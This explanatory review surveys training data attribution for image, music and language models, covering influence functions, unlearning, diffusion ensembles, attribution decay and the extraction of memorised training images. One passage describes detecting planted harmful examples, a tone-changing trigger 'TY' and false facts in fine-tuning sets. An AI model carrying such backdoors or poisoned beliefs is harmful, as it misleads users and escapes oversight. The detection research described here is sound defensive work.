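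*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026) avoids unlearning for each picture. Its slow method, TID, uses gradients to estimate how much the model's predictions for the output would shift without a given training image. The researchers distil TID into a faster method, TIDE, which builds embeddings from the generator's activations. TIDE adds noise to a picture, passes it through the generator and sums the activations after each block. A small trained network then condenses the sum to as few as 768 numbers. Attribution can run during generation because TIDE can compute the training images' embeddings in advance and the generator already computes the activations for a new picture.

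Liu and colleagues reran the seed consistency test with these results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

TIDE is still a similarity search on activations, but it is trained to follow estimates of what removal would do. It far outperforms ordinary embeddings on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, while on MSCOCO its lead over DINO is smaller than the standard error of either score. It also has to learn a new embedding for every generator and training set.

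### Unlearning generated music

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) applied the 2024 method to a text-to-music model trained on 115,000 tracks. They first unlearned 40 of the training tracks, one at a time, to see whether the method would rank each track as its own top source.

At first this failed badly, with an average rank of about 6,616. The model works with two-minute clips and pads shorter tracks with silence, so unlearning a short track mostly meant unlearning silence. When the researchers ignored the silence during unlearning, every track ranked first. They changed all the transformer layers, because changing only the weights that connect prompt and output, which had worked best for images, gave an average rank of 103.

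This is a weak test, since it only shows that a model which has unlearned a track gets worse at that track. Choi and colleagues did no retraining. For 16 newly generated pieces, they compared the unlearning scores with other methods and found a correlation of 0.46 with an audio embedding and 0.56 with a similarity measure based on the model's own activations. The methods partly agree, but this doesn't show which one is right. *TrueMuse*, a benchmark from October 2026, calls the lack of reliable ground truth a fundamental obstacle and addresses it by fine-tuning music models on known sources.

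Measuring the error on all 115,000 tracks took about five hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) puts the cost at about $250 per generated track. It also corrects press reports that the method could credit, say, 30 per cent of a song to the Beatles. The method scores individual tracks, and turning those scores into artists' shares is a separate problem.

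Some tracks may also score highly whatever the model generates. With one of their settings, Choi and colleagues saw the same short tracks turn up on many lists, and *ARIA* (2026) reports that attribution methods can rank music segments almost identically for different outputs. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, split each score into parts:

score = part common to all outputs + part common to similar outputs + remainder

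They found that the two common parts were substantial in all four music models they fine-tuned and with every gradient-based method they tried. A high score may therefore mean that a track matters to the model in general rather than to this song in particular.

### Unlearning a whole style

All these methods rank single works, whereas *GUDA* scores whole groups, such as styles. For each group, Murata and colleagues make a copy of the model that has unlearned that group, and use it in place of a model retrained without the group. The same copies can then be reused for any number of pictures.

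To unlearn a style, the researchers take a training picture in that style, say of a dog, and write a second prompt that keeps the dog but describes another style. They train the copy to respond to the picture's original prompt as the full model responds to the second one. Another term in the error keeps the copy's predictions for all other styles close to the full model's.

The prompts describe a style without naming it, mentioning, for example, energetic composition, dynamic forms and impasto (thickly applied paint). They replace the dataset's own prompts, which name the style, as in "A Dogs image in Abstractionism style". With a named style, a method could respond to the name rather than the picture. A model retrained without the style would also never have learned what the name means, so it could do badly on the prompt for that reason alone.

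*GUDA* compared its results with those from models retrained without each group. On CIFAR-10, where the groups are ten kinds of object, it agreed with retraining on the most influential group for 72.7 per cent of 2,048 pictures. DAS agreed with retraining for 71.6 per cent and CLIP similarity for 66.2 per cent. *GUDA* had a clearer advantage in speed. It took two hours of computing, against 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

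Styles were harder to trace. In a test with 16 styles and 320 pictures, *GUDA*'s top style matched retraining's 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.8 per cent for CLIP similarity and 4.7 per cent for the 2024 unlearning method, which is below the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. *GUDA*'s ordering of all 16 styles had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the ordering from the retrained models. Those models themselves capture only the last stage of training.

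The result also depends on the unlearning technique. With another published technique, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.9 per cent, below that of CLIP similarity, so two analysts who chose different techniques could credit different groups. Models built from separately trained components avoid this problem. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, recombining the components without a source gives exactly the model trained without it, whereas *GUDA* only approximates that model.

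### From thousands of images to one artist

The retraining tests give good evidence that large groups of training images matter and that some methods can find them. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) adds that removing a whole style from ArtBench changes the denoising process in a structured way. But the groups are far larger than most artists' portfolios. Two per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 photographs, and two per cent of MSCOCO is more than 2,300. In the seed consistency test, a picture may also change because of images removed for the other 19 pictures.

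A rough calculation from the MSCOCO results shows how small one artist's effect could be. Removing the 500 highest-ranked images raised the error by about 2.1 thousandths more than random removal did. If all 500 contributed equally, an artist with 20 of them would account for about 0.08 thousandths, which is half the standard error even after averaging over 110 pictures. The artist's images might matter more than the average image on the list, or other images might make up for their loss entirely. Removing all 500 together can't show which is true.

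## How well can a language model's text be traced to its training texts?

Text allows stricter tests of attribution than pictures do. Researchers can remove every sentence that mentions a certain fact or uses a certain word, but they can't remove every example of a style of brushwork. They can then check whether an attribution method finds the sentences they removed. They can also search a training set for an output's exact words.

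### Looking for the source of a fact

According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. Grosse's group read the top-ranked texts and concluded that the influence scores depended more on surface features of the wording than on its meaning.

Researchers later tested whether influence scores could find the documents behind a factual answer. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting the fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) tested their own method, TrackStar, which compresses gradients much as TRAK does and scales them to the same length so that unusually large ones don't dominate. TrackStar did worse than BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, at finding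 texts that state a fact. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query, counting rare words more heavily, and doesn't use the model.

But BM25 could score higher in this comparison and still be worse at finding the texts that caused a model's output. The studies couldn't show whether it was, because nobody knew which texts the models had learned the facts from.

### Removing a construction and looking for it

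Sindlinger and colleagues created cases in which they knew which training sentences an ability depended on. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and filtered out the training sentences that had it. They trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered set, and checked that the second model lacked the corresponding ability. Then they tested whether influence functions, applied to the first model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

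Their models had 125 million or 356 million parameters and used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers trained them from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. To test grammar, they gave a model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

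They ranked training sentences by the difference between two influence scores:

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

The subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences share, such as their subject. The researchers ranked a sample of five million sentences for each construction and used only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The table shows results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed text.

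| Construction | Correct / incorrect example | Accuracy before and after removal | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands (word order in questions) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
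| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC, which approximates the curvature most closely, did best on all four constructions. Even so, text that the researchers had not removed made up about half of its top ten results for two constructions and 70 per cent for reflexive pronouns.

BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse on quantifiers and polarity items, but it was right every time on reflexive pronouns. That perfect score isn't surprising, since the researchers had picked out the reflexive sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and BM25 matches texts on the same words.

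The contrast also needs an incorrect sentence to subtract, which someone tracing an ordinary output doesn't have. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results barely changed for quantifiers and wh-islands but became much worse for polarity items and reflexives.

Some apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the filters. In a hand-checked sample, the wh-island filter caught only 62 per cent of the sentences it should have, and the quantifier filter caught 78 per cent. A method that correctly found one of the missed sentences would have been marked wrong. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between training runs.

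### Facts are harder to remove

For the factual test, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. If the full model knew one of these facts, they removed the training sentences containing both names. They also removed sentences containing just one of the names, unless that name was very common.

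A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia got 659 of 3,221 such facts right. A model retrained after the removal still got 398 of those right, or 60 per cent. It may have produced some of them by favouring common answers or by inferring them from related facts, and the filter may have missed unusual names for the same place. The retrained model also got 158 facts right that the original model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about Warsaw, for instance, stopped Warsaw from competing with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

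They then looked for the sources of the 261 facts the model had lost. At most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences contained both names, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. The model trained on Common Corpus lost 52 facts, and the best result for those was 35 per cent. BM25 did worse here, but contrasting a correct statement with a false one puts it at a disadvantage. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so BM25 ranks any sentence about France highly. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

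Most of the other top-ranked texts had some connection with the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names. An overlapping 22 per cent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight when the text around it is short. A smaller share expressed the right relation, such as "capital of", but about another place or no place.

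The grammar tests gave similar results. Most of the top-ranked sentences without the construction had something related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself". These sentences may have real influence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of 15 constructions in which removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So a high ranking can be correct even when the text lacks the property a reader would look for, and a low score in the table doesn't show how often the method was wrong about influence.

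Most of the removed sentences that K-FAC found had the same key word as the test sentence. For the largest model, 79 per cent of the hits for polarity items shared the key word, as did at least 88 per cent for each of the other constructions. This fits what Grosse's group saw in 2023, although both groups expect larger models to draw on more abstract similarities.

### Removing texts one at a time

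Retraining without a whole class of sentences doesn't show what any single text contributed. To measure that directly, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. They then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. To separate the effects of removing a passage from random variation, they repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Within each repetition, every run used the same starting parameters and order of data.

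For each of 487 test passages, they compared the measured effects of the 50 removals with the predicted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.36 for an earlier one, LoGRA. Both are much higher than the correlations of about zero that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch, though averaging over 50 seeds probably accounts for part of the improvement. A correlation of 0.40 still means that many training passages are ranked in the wrong order. Each passage also made up a thousandth of the training set, a far larger share than any one text has in a commercial model's training set.

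LoRIF is an influence function that needs less storage. Influence functions of this kind keep a compressed gradient for every training text. For one layer, this might be a table of 192 by 192 numbers. LoRIF approximates the table by multiplying a single column by a single row, so it can store 384 numbers instead of 36,864. The space saved allows LoRIF to compress the gradients less before this step, which improves the scores.

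Li and colleagues also ran a larger test with 232,585 training passages and ten test passages. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked passages, retrained, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Removing the top 128 raised perplexity by 0.87 on average, and removing the bottom 128 lowered it by 0.07. When they removed a quarter of the training set, perplexity rose by 13.1 for the highest-ranked passages and fell by 4.2 for the lowest-ranked. Both removals leave the same number of training passages, so the difference must come from which passages were removed. This is strong evidence that the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked passages differ as the theory predicts, at least for a small model.

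Changing a model's behaviour this way has proved harder. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to select the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage declining and the 2.5 per cent that should most discourage it. One example selected to encourage declining paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with an explanation that a fictional character doesn't have one.

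Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The models declined more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with attempts to answer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

The high-scoring examples were therefore places where the model was easy to change, but the behaviour didn't depend on what they originally said. This is a serious weakness for attribution, because an example's contribution is defined by what changes when it is deleted. The result is compatible with the perplexity test, because Li and colleagues measured how well the model predicted particular passages, which is close to what an influence score estimates, whereas Luo and colleagues measured a general habit that the model could also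 have learned from many other examples.

### Tracing through activations

Representation gradient tracing, or RepT, compares activations and the gradients of those activations instead of the gradients of the parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed it to find the training examples behind a model's bad answers. For each training example and each bad answer, they build a signature:

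signature = (activation at the last token of the prompt, gradient at the first token of the answer)

Each signature has two parts, an activation and a gradient, both taken from a single layer. The activation summarises what the prompt is about, and the gradient describes how the activations would have to change to make the given answer more likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between two signatures. Each signature has only a few thousand numbers, so it takes little memory to store.

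The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary and planted examples. Some planted examples were harmful, some contained a trigger that changed the tone of the answer, and some stated false facts, such as calling silver "Na", the symbol for sodium. Planted examples made up almost all of the 100 training examples that RepT ranked highest for the harmful answers and the trigger, and 88 to 98 per cent for the false facts. The gradient-based methods reached at most 56 per cent in any test, and at most 10 per cent for the trigger.

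RepT can also score single tokens. In the silver example, it highlighted the word "Na" in the training texts.

This is useful for cleaning up a fine-tuning set, but the test was easy for a method based on resemblance because the planted examples were similar to one another and to the test questions. The trigger was the prefix "TY", which a keyword search should also find, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient-based methods. They also didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. In the *LoRIF* experiments, a simpler comparison of activations, without the gradient part, had a linear datamodeling score of 0.01. LoRIF scored 0.34, TrackStar 0.26 and the much slower EK-FAC 0.39. Similar activations may therefore show that two texts are of the same kind but be almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

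### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four used gradients, three used the model's activations or attention patterns, two used embeddings from separate models, and three, including BM25, counted shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and had every method rank 1,000 training documents per model.

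Methods of the same type agreed moderately with each other but little with methods of other types. Gradient-based rankings were practically unrelated to embedding-based ones. The pattern was much the same for all seven models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tried a more lenient test. They took pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were reliably more than 75 per cent accurate only between methods of the same type. Between methods of different types, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the researchers fitted a separate prediction rule for each output, and such a rule can be accurate even when two methods rank the documents in opposite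 orders.

Individual cases help explain the disagreement. BM25 often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions. Gradients, activations and embeddings sometimes matched refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, which share little beyond being stock responses.

Rankings can differ even between versions of one method. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three implementations of the K-FAC calculation on a small set of test pairs. Two of them, which store compressed gradents, agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third, which follows the procedure of Grosse's group, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two, although it found nearly as many of the removed sentences.

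The choice of method can therefore determine the result. A publisher could try several methods and report the one that ranks its texts highest, while a developer could report the one that ranks them lowest. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could do this even after other methods had given negative results. They didn't compare the rankings with retraining, so their study doesn't show which method is right. A claim about influence is more credible if its author named the method in advance and tested it by retraining a similar model.

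### Matching exact words

OLMoTrace (2025) searches trillions of training tokens for passages that appear word for word in a model's output, rather than estimating influence. A match proves that the words were in the training data, and anyone can check it by comparing the two texts. A long, unusual match is also good evidence that the model learned the passage from that text or a copy.

Short matches are much weaker evidence of a source, because a model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from any particular document. Even a long match may not identify a single source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact repeats from their sample of Common Corpus, the number of sentences fell from 341 million to 163 million. Many of the repeats were standard wording from patents and government filings. A search can list all the copies of a sentence, but it can't show which one the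 model learned from or who wrote it first.

Exact matching also misses anything a model learned from texts with different wording, such as paraphrases and translations. Schoenegger and Roth consider shared words a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning, which aims to teach a way of responding rather than particular sentences.

A match also doesn't show that the model needed the text. A search would find many sentences that name both Warsaw and Poland, but the Wikipedia model kept most of the facts it was tested on even without such sentences.

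## Can an output still be traced to one artist when the training set is large?

Removing hundreds or thousands of training images together can change a generated picture, but an artist usually wants to know the effect of a single portfolio. Dai and Gifford removed one source at a time from models trained on up to 162,770 images. The more images a model had trained on, the less removing any one source changed its pictures, an effect they call attribution decay.

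### Switching off the components that saw a source

Retraining a model without each of 744 artists in turn would take 745 training runs, including one on the full data. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, a design from *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023). An ensemble consists of diffusion models, called components, that are trained independently on different but overlapping parts of the data. At each generation step, every component predicts the noise in the picture, and the program uses the average prediction. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain artist, the program leaves out every component trained on that artist's work and generates the picture again from the same starting noise.

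The remaining components have never processed those works, so nothing has to be estimated. The difficulty is to remove one artist without also losing others. Dai and Gifford give each artist a code, which is a row of ones and zeros with one digit per component. A component trains on an artist's works only if the artist's code has a 1 in that component's position. No two artists share a code, and all codes contain the same number of ones. With 12 components and six ones in each code, the number of possible codes is

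12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

This is enough for 744 artists, so 12 trainings can replace 745. Each extra component nearly doubles the number of codes, so the method remains practical for thousands of sources.

Switching off artist A's six components leaves every other artist with at least one component still on. Every code has six ones and no two artists can have the same code, so no other artist's six components can all be among A's.

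The researchers used more components than the minimum. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports using 24 components for the 744 artists and 22 for a collection of 50,000 artworks by 2,108 artists. Each component trained on about half of the data. On a standard measure of image quality, the ensembles' scores were rarely much more than twice or much less than half those of ordinary diffusion models.

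The removal may be incomplete for art because the art ensembles generate pictures in a compressed form, which a separate network taken from Stable Diffusion turns into full images. That network was trained on a vast collection that may have included the same paintings, and it stays active. For pictures of people, Dai and Gifford also trained their own compression network on separate photographs, which rules out any overlap.

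Removing a source also switches off about half of the ensemble, including some of the components that trained on the other artists. A moderate change in the picture is therefore hard to interpret, because some of it may come from running a smaller ensemble. A nearly unchanged picture is stronger evidence that the picture did not depend on the source, because the removal disturbed the model more than the loss of one artist alone would.

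### The largest change that one removal can make

For each generated picture, the researchers remove every source in turn and record the largest change. They call it the counterfactual radius:

counterfactual radius of y = the largest value, over all sources s, of distance(y, y without s)

Here y is the original picture, and "y without s" is the picture that the same noise produces after s is removed. If the radius is small, no single source made much difference. The researchers measured the distance between the pictures' pixels and between their CLIP embeddings.

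They trained 24 ensembles on subsets of seven public image collections, which contain handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects, celebrities' faces and art. A source was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all images of one person in six and all works by one artist in two. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged the radii. The averages roughly followed an inverse power law:

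mean radius ≈ a × N^(−b)

N is the number of training images, and a and b are positive numbers chosen to fit the results. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the training set divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the formula accounts for 85 per cent of the variation between ensembles in pixel distance but only 59 per cent in CLIP distance, so the kind of picture probably matters as well as the number of training images.

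The radius was significantly smaller for the largest training sets than for the smallest, whether the sources were images, people or artists. This drop is not a side effect of taking the maximum change, because a larger set usually has more sources to remove, which by chance alone would tend to make the maximum larger.

Dai and Gifford also tested several other explanations. In every test in the table, the radius fell significantly as the training set grew, on both distance measures.

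| Question | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trend come from using ensembles? | Retrain ordinary models without each image, 1,282 models in all | 256 and 1,024 digits |
| Is each removal just a smaller share of a larger set? | Always remove one of 96 random groups | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Do small sets matter more because the model sees each image more often? | Use the same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
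| Does the trend hold with text prompts? | Train ensembles that take prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |
| Does it hold with category labels? | Train ensembles that take a label | 256 to 8,192 digits |

The test with 96 groups is the most informative. Removing one group takes away the same fraction of the training set at either size, about three of 256 images or about 85 of 8,192. Removing the 85 images still changed the generated pictures less than removing the three, so attribution decay isn't simply the result of removing a smaller fraction of the data.

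The trend could also be an artifact of using ensembles. Components trained on more data may agree more closely, in which case switching off half of them would change the output less, whichever source the researchers were trying to remove. The retrained models, which did not use ensembles, showed the same trend, but the researchers could check this only for up to 1,024 digits.

Complete independence from every single source is rare. Dai and Gifford tested for it using digits whose pixels were either black or white, so that two pictures could be exactly the same. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that they stayed the same whichever source was removed. The conditions favoured this result, because each of the 20 components trained on only a tenth of the data, and removing one of the 190 groups of digits left most of the ensemble running. Calling any other picture "unattributable"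 requires choosing a threshold below which its radius counts as small.

### How much of this evidence is about artists?

Only two of the 24 ensembles used artists as sources. They produced the two pictures described earlier, one that changed markedly without Robert Campin's works and one that hardly changed without Thomas Jones's. The first ensemble trained on 1,336 portraits by 744 artists, and the second on the 50,000 artworks. The larger collection also covers many subjects and has about 24 works per artist on average, while the portraits include fewer than two. With only one ensemble for each collection, nobody can separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences. The earlier version of the study included a third ensemble with artists as sources, trained on 6,414 landscapes by 946 artists.

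Neither of the two art ensembles took prompts, and the test with text prompts used celebrities' faces, so the study contains no picture that a model made "in the style of Thomas Jones". Many artists worry about that kind of prompt, and removing an artist's works might matter far more there, because the works probably provide most of the connection between the artist's name and a way of painting. Verma and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least a hundred or so of an artist's images before it can imitate the artist. Their estimates also suggest that a portfolio can matter as a whole, although they didn't remove any portfolios from the training data.

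### When the nearest match is not a cause

Dai and Gifford also measured how often a similarity search returns a source that the model didn't need to generate the picture. Suppose the search returns Jones as the nearest match. The program removes Jones's works from the model, generates the picture again and repeats the search, keeping his works among the candidates. If the nearest match is still Jones, his works weren't needed to produce the resemblance.

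The nearest match can also change by accident, because even the removal of an irrelevant source alters the picture slightly. The researchers therefore estimate two probabilities:

p₁ = the probability that the match stays the same after removing the matched source

p₂ = the probability that it stays the same after removing a random other source

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

For example, if the match survives its own removal for 60 of 100 pictures and a random removal for 80, the rate is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Without this division, accidental changes would make the search look more accurate than it is.

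The false attribution rate was higher for ensembles trained on more data, whether similarity was measured by pixel or CLIP distance. To rule out differences between collections as the cause, Dai and Gifford trained two series of 62 ensembles, one on digits and one on pictures of clothing, and tested 1,024 pictures from each ensemble. The rate rose almost steadily with training set size in both series, though faster in one than in the other. Paul Melcher, a consultant who has worked in photo licensing for over 20 years, writes in Kaptur that the rate approaches 1, and that with tens of thousands of training images the nearest match is almost never the actual cause.

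That conclusion is a little too strong, because the test treats a match as either right or wrong. If removing Jones's work made a castle fainter but left the picture closer to his view than to anything else, the match would count as false even though his work had contributed. The formula also assumes that accidental changes are about equally likely whether or not the match was right. The researchers tested pixel distance and general-purpose encoders, not the embeddings that Wang and colleagues trained to predict the effects of removal.

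An approximate method can produce a more plausible-looking list of sources than exact removal does, which is another reason not to judge an attribution by whether the images look alike. In an experiment in the earlier version, Dai and Gifford listed, for each of 1,024 generated pictures, the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. With 384 training images, the two lists would share an image by chance for about 159 pictures. They overlapped for 272 pictures when the researchers removed images by switching off components and for 283 when they removed them by retraining. When the researchers instead used derivatives to estimate the effect of switching off components, the lists overlapped for 838 pictures.

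### Two paintings, either of which is enough

In its announcement of the study, MIT summarises the researchers' reasoning that if removing something changes nothing, "it can't be said to be responsible for anything". Dai applies this to each piece of data in turn and concludes that it makes little sense to attribute the output to any single piece.

But a picture can depend on several sources without depending on any one of them, as in the earlier example with four groups of training data. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical paintings of a harbour, A and B, and the model can generate the harbour only if it was trained on at least one of them. The picture's counterfactual radius is then zero, so it counts as unattributable, yet "A or B" would be a precise answer to where it came from. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard objection to defining a cause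 as something without which the effect would not have happened.

The radius could also be zero because ten thousand harbour pictures each had a small effect on the model, in which case there would be no short list of sources. The radius can't distinguish this case from that of the two paintings, although the difference matters a great deal to the painters of A and B.

Removing sources together would distinguish them, but Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they didn't consider such removals. The 2,108 artists in their larger art collection form about 2.2 million pairs, before counting larger groups. Their codes also guarantee safe removal of only one artist at a time. If A's painter is in components 1 to 6 and B's is in components 7 to 12, removing both switches off the whole ensemble.

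Larger sources leave a measurable trace, even in Dai and Gifford's experiments. When they treated each of the ten digits as a source and removed all images of one digit, the models generated that digit less often, whether the researchers switched off components or retrained. At the extreme, every generated picture is attributable to the whole training set. It is still unclear which groups between a single artist and the whole set are large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough to be worth naming as a source.

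Dai accepts that the model wouldn't exist if every artwork were taken out, as Yavuz (2026) reports in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column in *The Art Newspaper*. So although a picture depends on artists as a group, it may not depend on any single one. How to share credit among them is a separate problem.

The same gap affects a use that Dai and Gifford propose for their method. A company could keep generating pictures until one has a small enough radius, and offer it as guaranteed to be unattributable. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such techniques to show that they aren't making derivatives of individual people or works. The harbour would pass this check, which rejects pictures that depend on one source but not those that depend on several interchangeable ones.

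### Why more data might hide a source

Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy causes attribution decay. In a large training set, many images contain the same features, so if one source is missing, the model can learn those features from others. In a small set, a feature may appear in only one source.

If they are right, removing duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute, even though developers do it to reduce copying. The decay should also occur in other kinds of generative model, because the redundancy is in the data. The researchers tested neither prediction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their language model kept 60 per cent of its facts after they removed the sentences stating them. This fits the conjecture, but they didn't measure how the effect changes with the amount of data.

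Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images. That is over 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble was trained on, and 20,000 times as many as the larger art ensemble. In the earlier version of the study, Dai and Gifford extended their fitted line to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. Redundancy makes this plausible, but the prediction goes far beyond the data.

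The prediction is also about averages. Dai and Gifford note that a model can still generate an attributable picture, no matter how much data it was trained on.

### Pictures that copy their source

The clearest exceptions are memorised outputs, which nearly copy a training image. Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million images. Yet in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues prompted it with "Ann Graham Lotz" and got a near-identical copy of a photograph of her from the training set.

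They counted a training image a as extracted if some generated picture b was close enough to it by this measure:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (a_i − b_i)² / d )

The a_i and b_i are the pixel values of the two pictures, and d is the number of values. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and for the photograph of Lotz it was 0.031. The definition is deliberately narrow. A generated picture of Barack Obama was entirely recognisable but didn't count, because it was more than 0.3 from every training image.

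To find copies, the researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite starting from different noise, they suspected that the model was reproducing a memorised image. To avoid matching pictures that shared only a grey background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged how similar two pictures were by the pair of corresponding tiles that differed most.

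Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, report 109 copies from this search. Dai and Gifford put the rate at around one in a million, so such copies have little effect on an average. But the risk is concentrated in particular prompts. If the model has memorised someone's photograph, the right caption may produce a copy at least once in every 50 attempts.

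Models also copy training images at the scale where Dai and Gifford observed attribution decay. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small photographs. Researchers generated about a million pictures without prompts and recovered 1,280 different training images. The average radius can therefore be low even when a small number of pictures have an obvious source.

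Later searches found copies that Nasr and colleagues' definition would miss. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) identified "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives colours and textures as typical changes. It also describes cases where the caption of one training image produces a copy of a different one, so the prompt doesn't always identify the source.

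Webster's search needed far less computing because it could discard most candidates after a single denoising step, when memorised pictures tend to have clear edges and others are still blurred. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that template copies still appeared in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the data.

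Yarkoni and colleagues showed that such copies can appear by accident. They collected 108 ordinary product phrases, such as "area rug", from shopping websites, and added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". They generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one recognisable template, for a total of 67 templates. They traced several pictures to their sources by using reverse image search and looking through the shopping sites. One model generated the face of a real person from the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt".

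Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay protects the privacy of people in the training data, because generated faces often don't depend on any one of them. That may be true for most faces, but it doesn't protect the person in the T-shirt picture.

These templates probably arose in a similar way to the example of the two paintings. Print-on-demand companies place thousands of designs on the same photograph of a person in a T-shirt, and the results spread across many websites. If a model has learned the photograph from a thousand such images, removing one of them would probably change nothing. A test that removed one file at a time could then classify a near-copy as unattributable. The right test would remove every version of the photograph, but finding them all is hard. Yarkoni and colleagues observed that duplicate detectors often missed variants of the same template.

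*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* cites work showing that text prompts contribute about as much to copying as duplication does, and that models without prompts copy much less often. Most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had no prompts, so they probably copied less than a commercial generator trained on the same images would.

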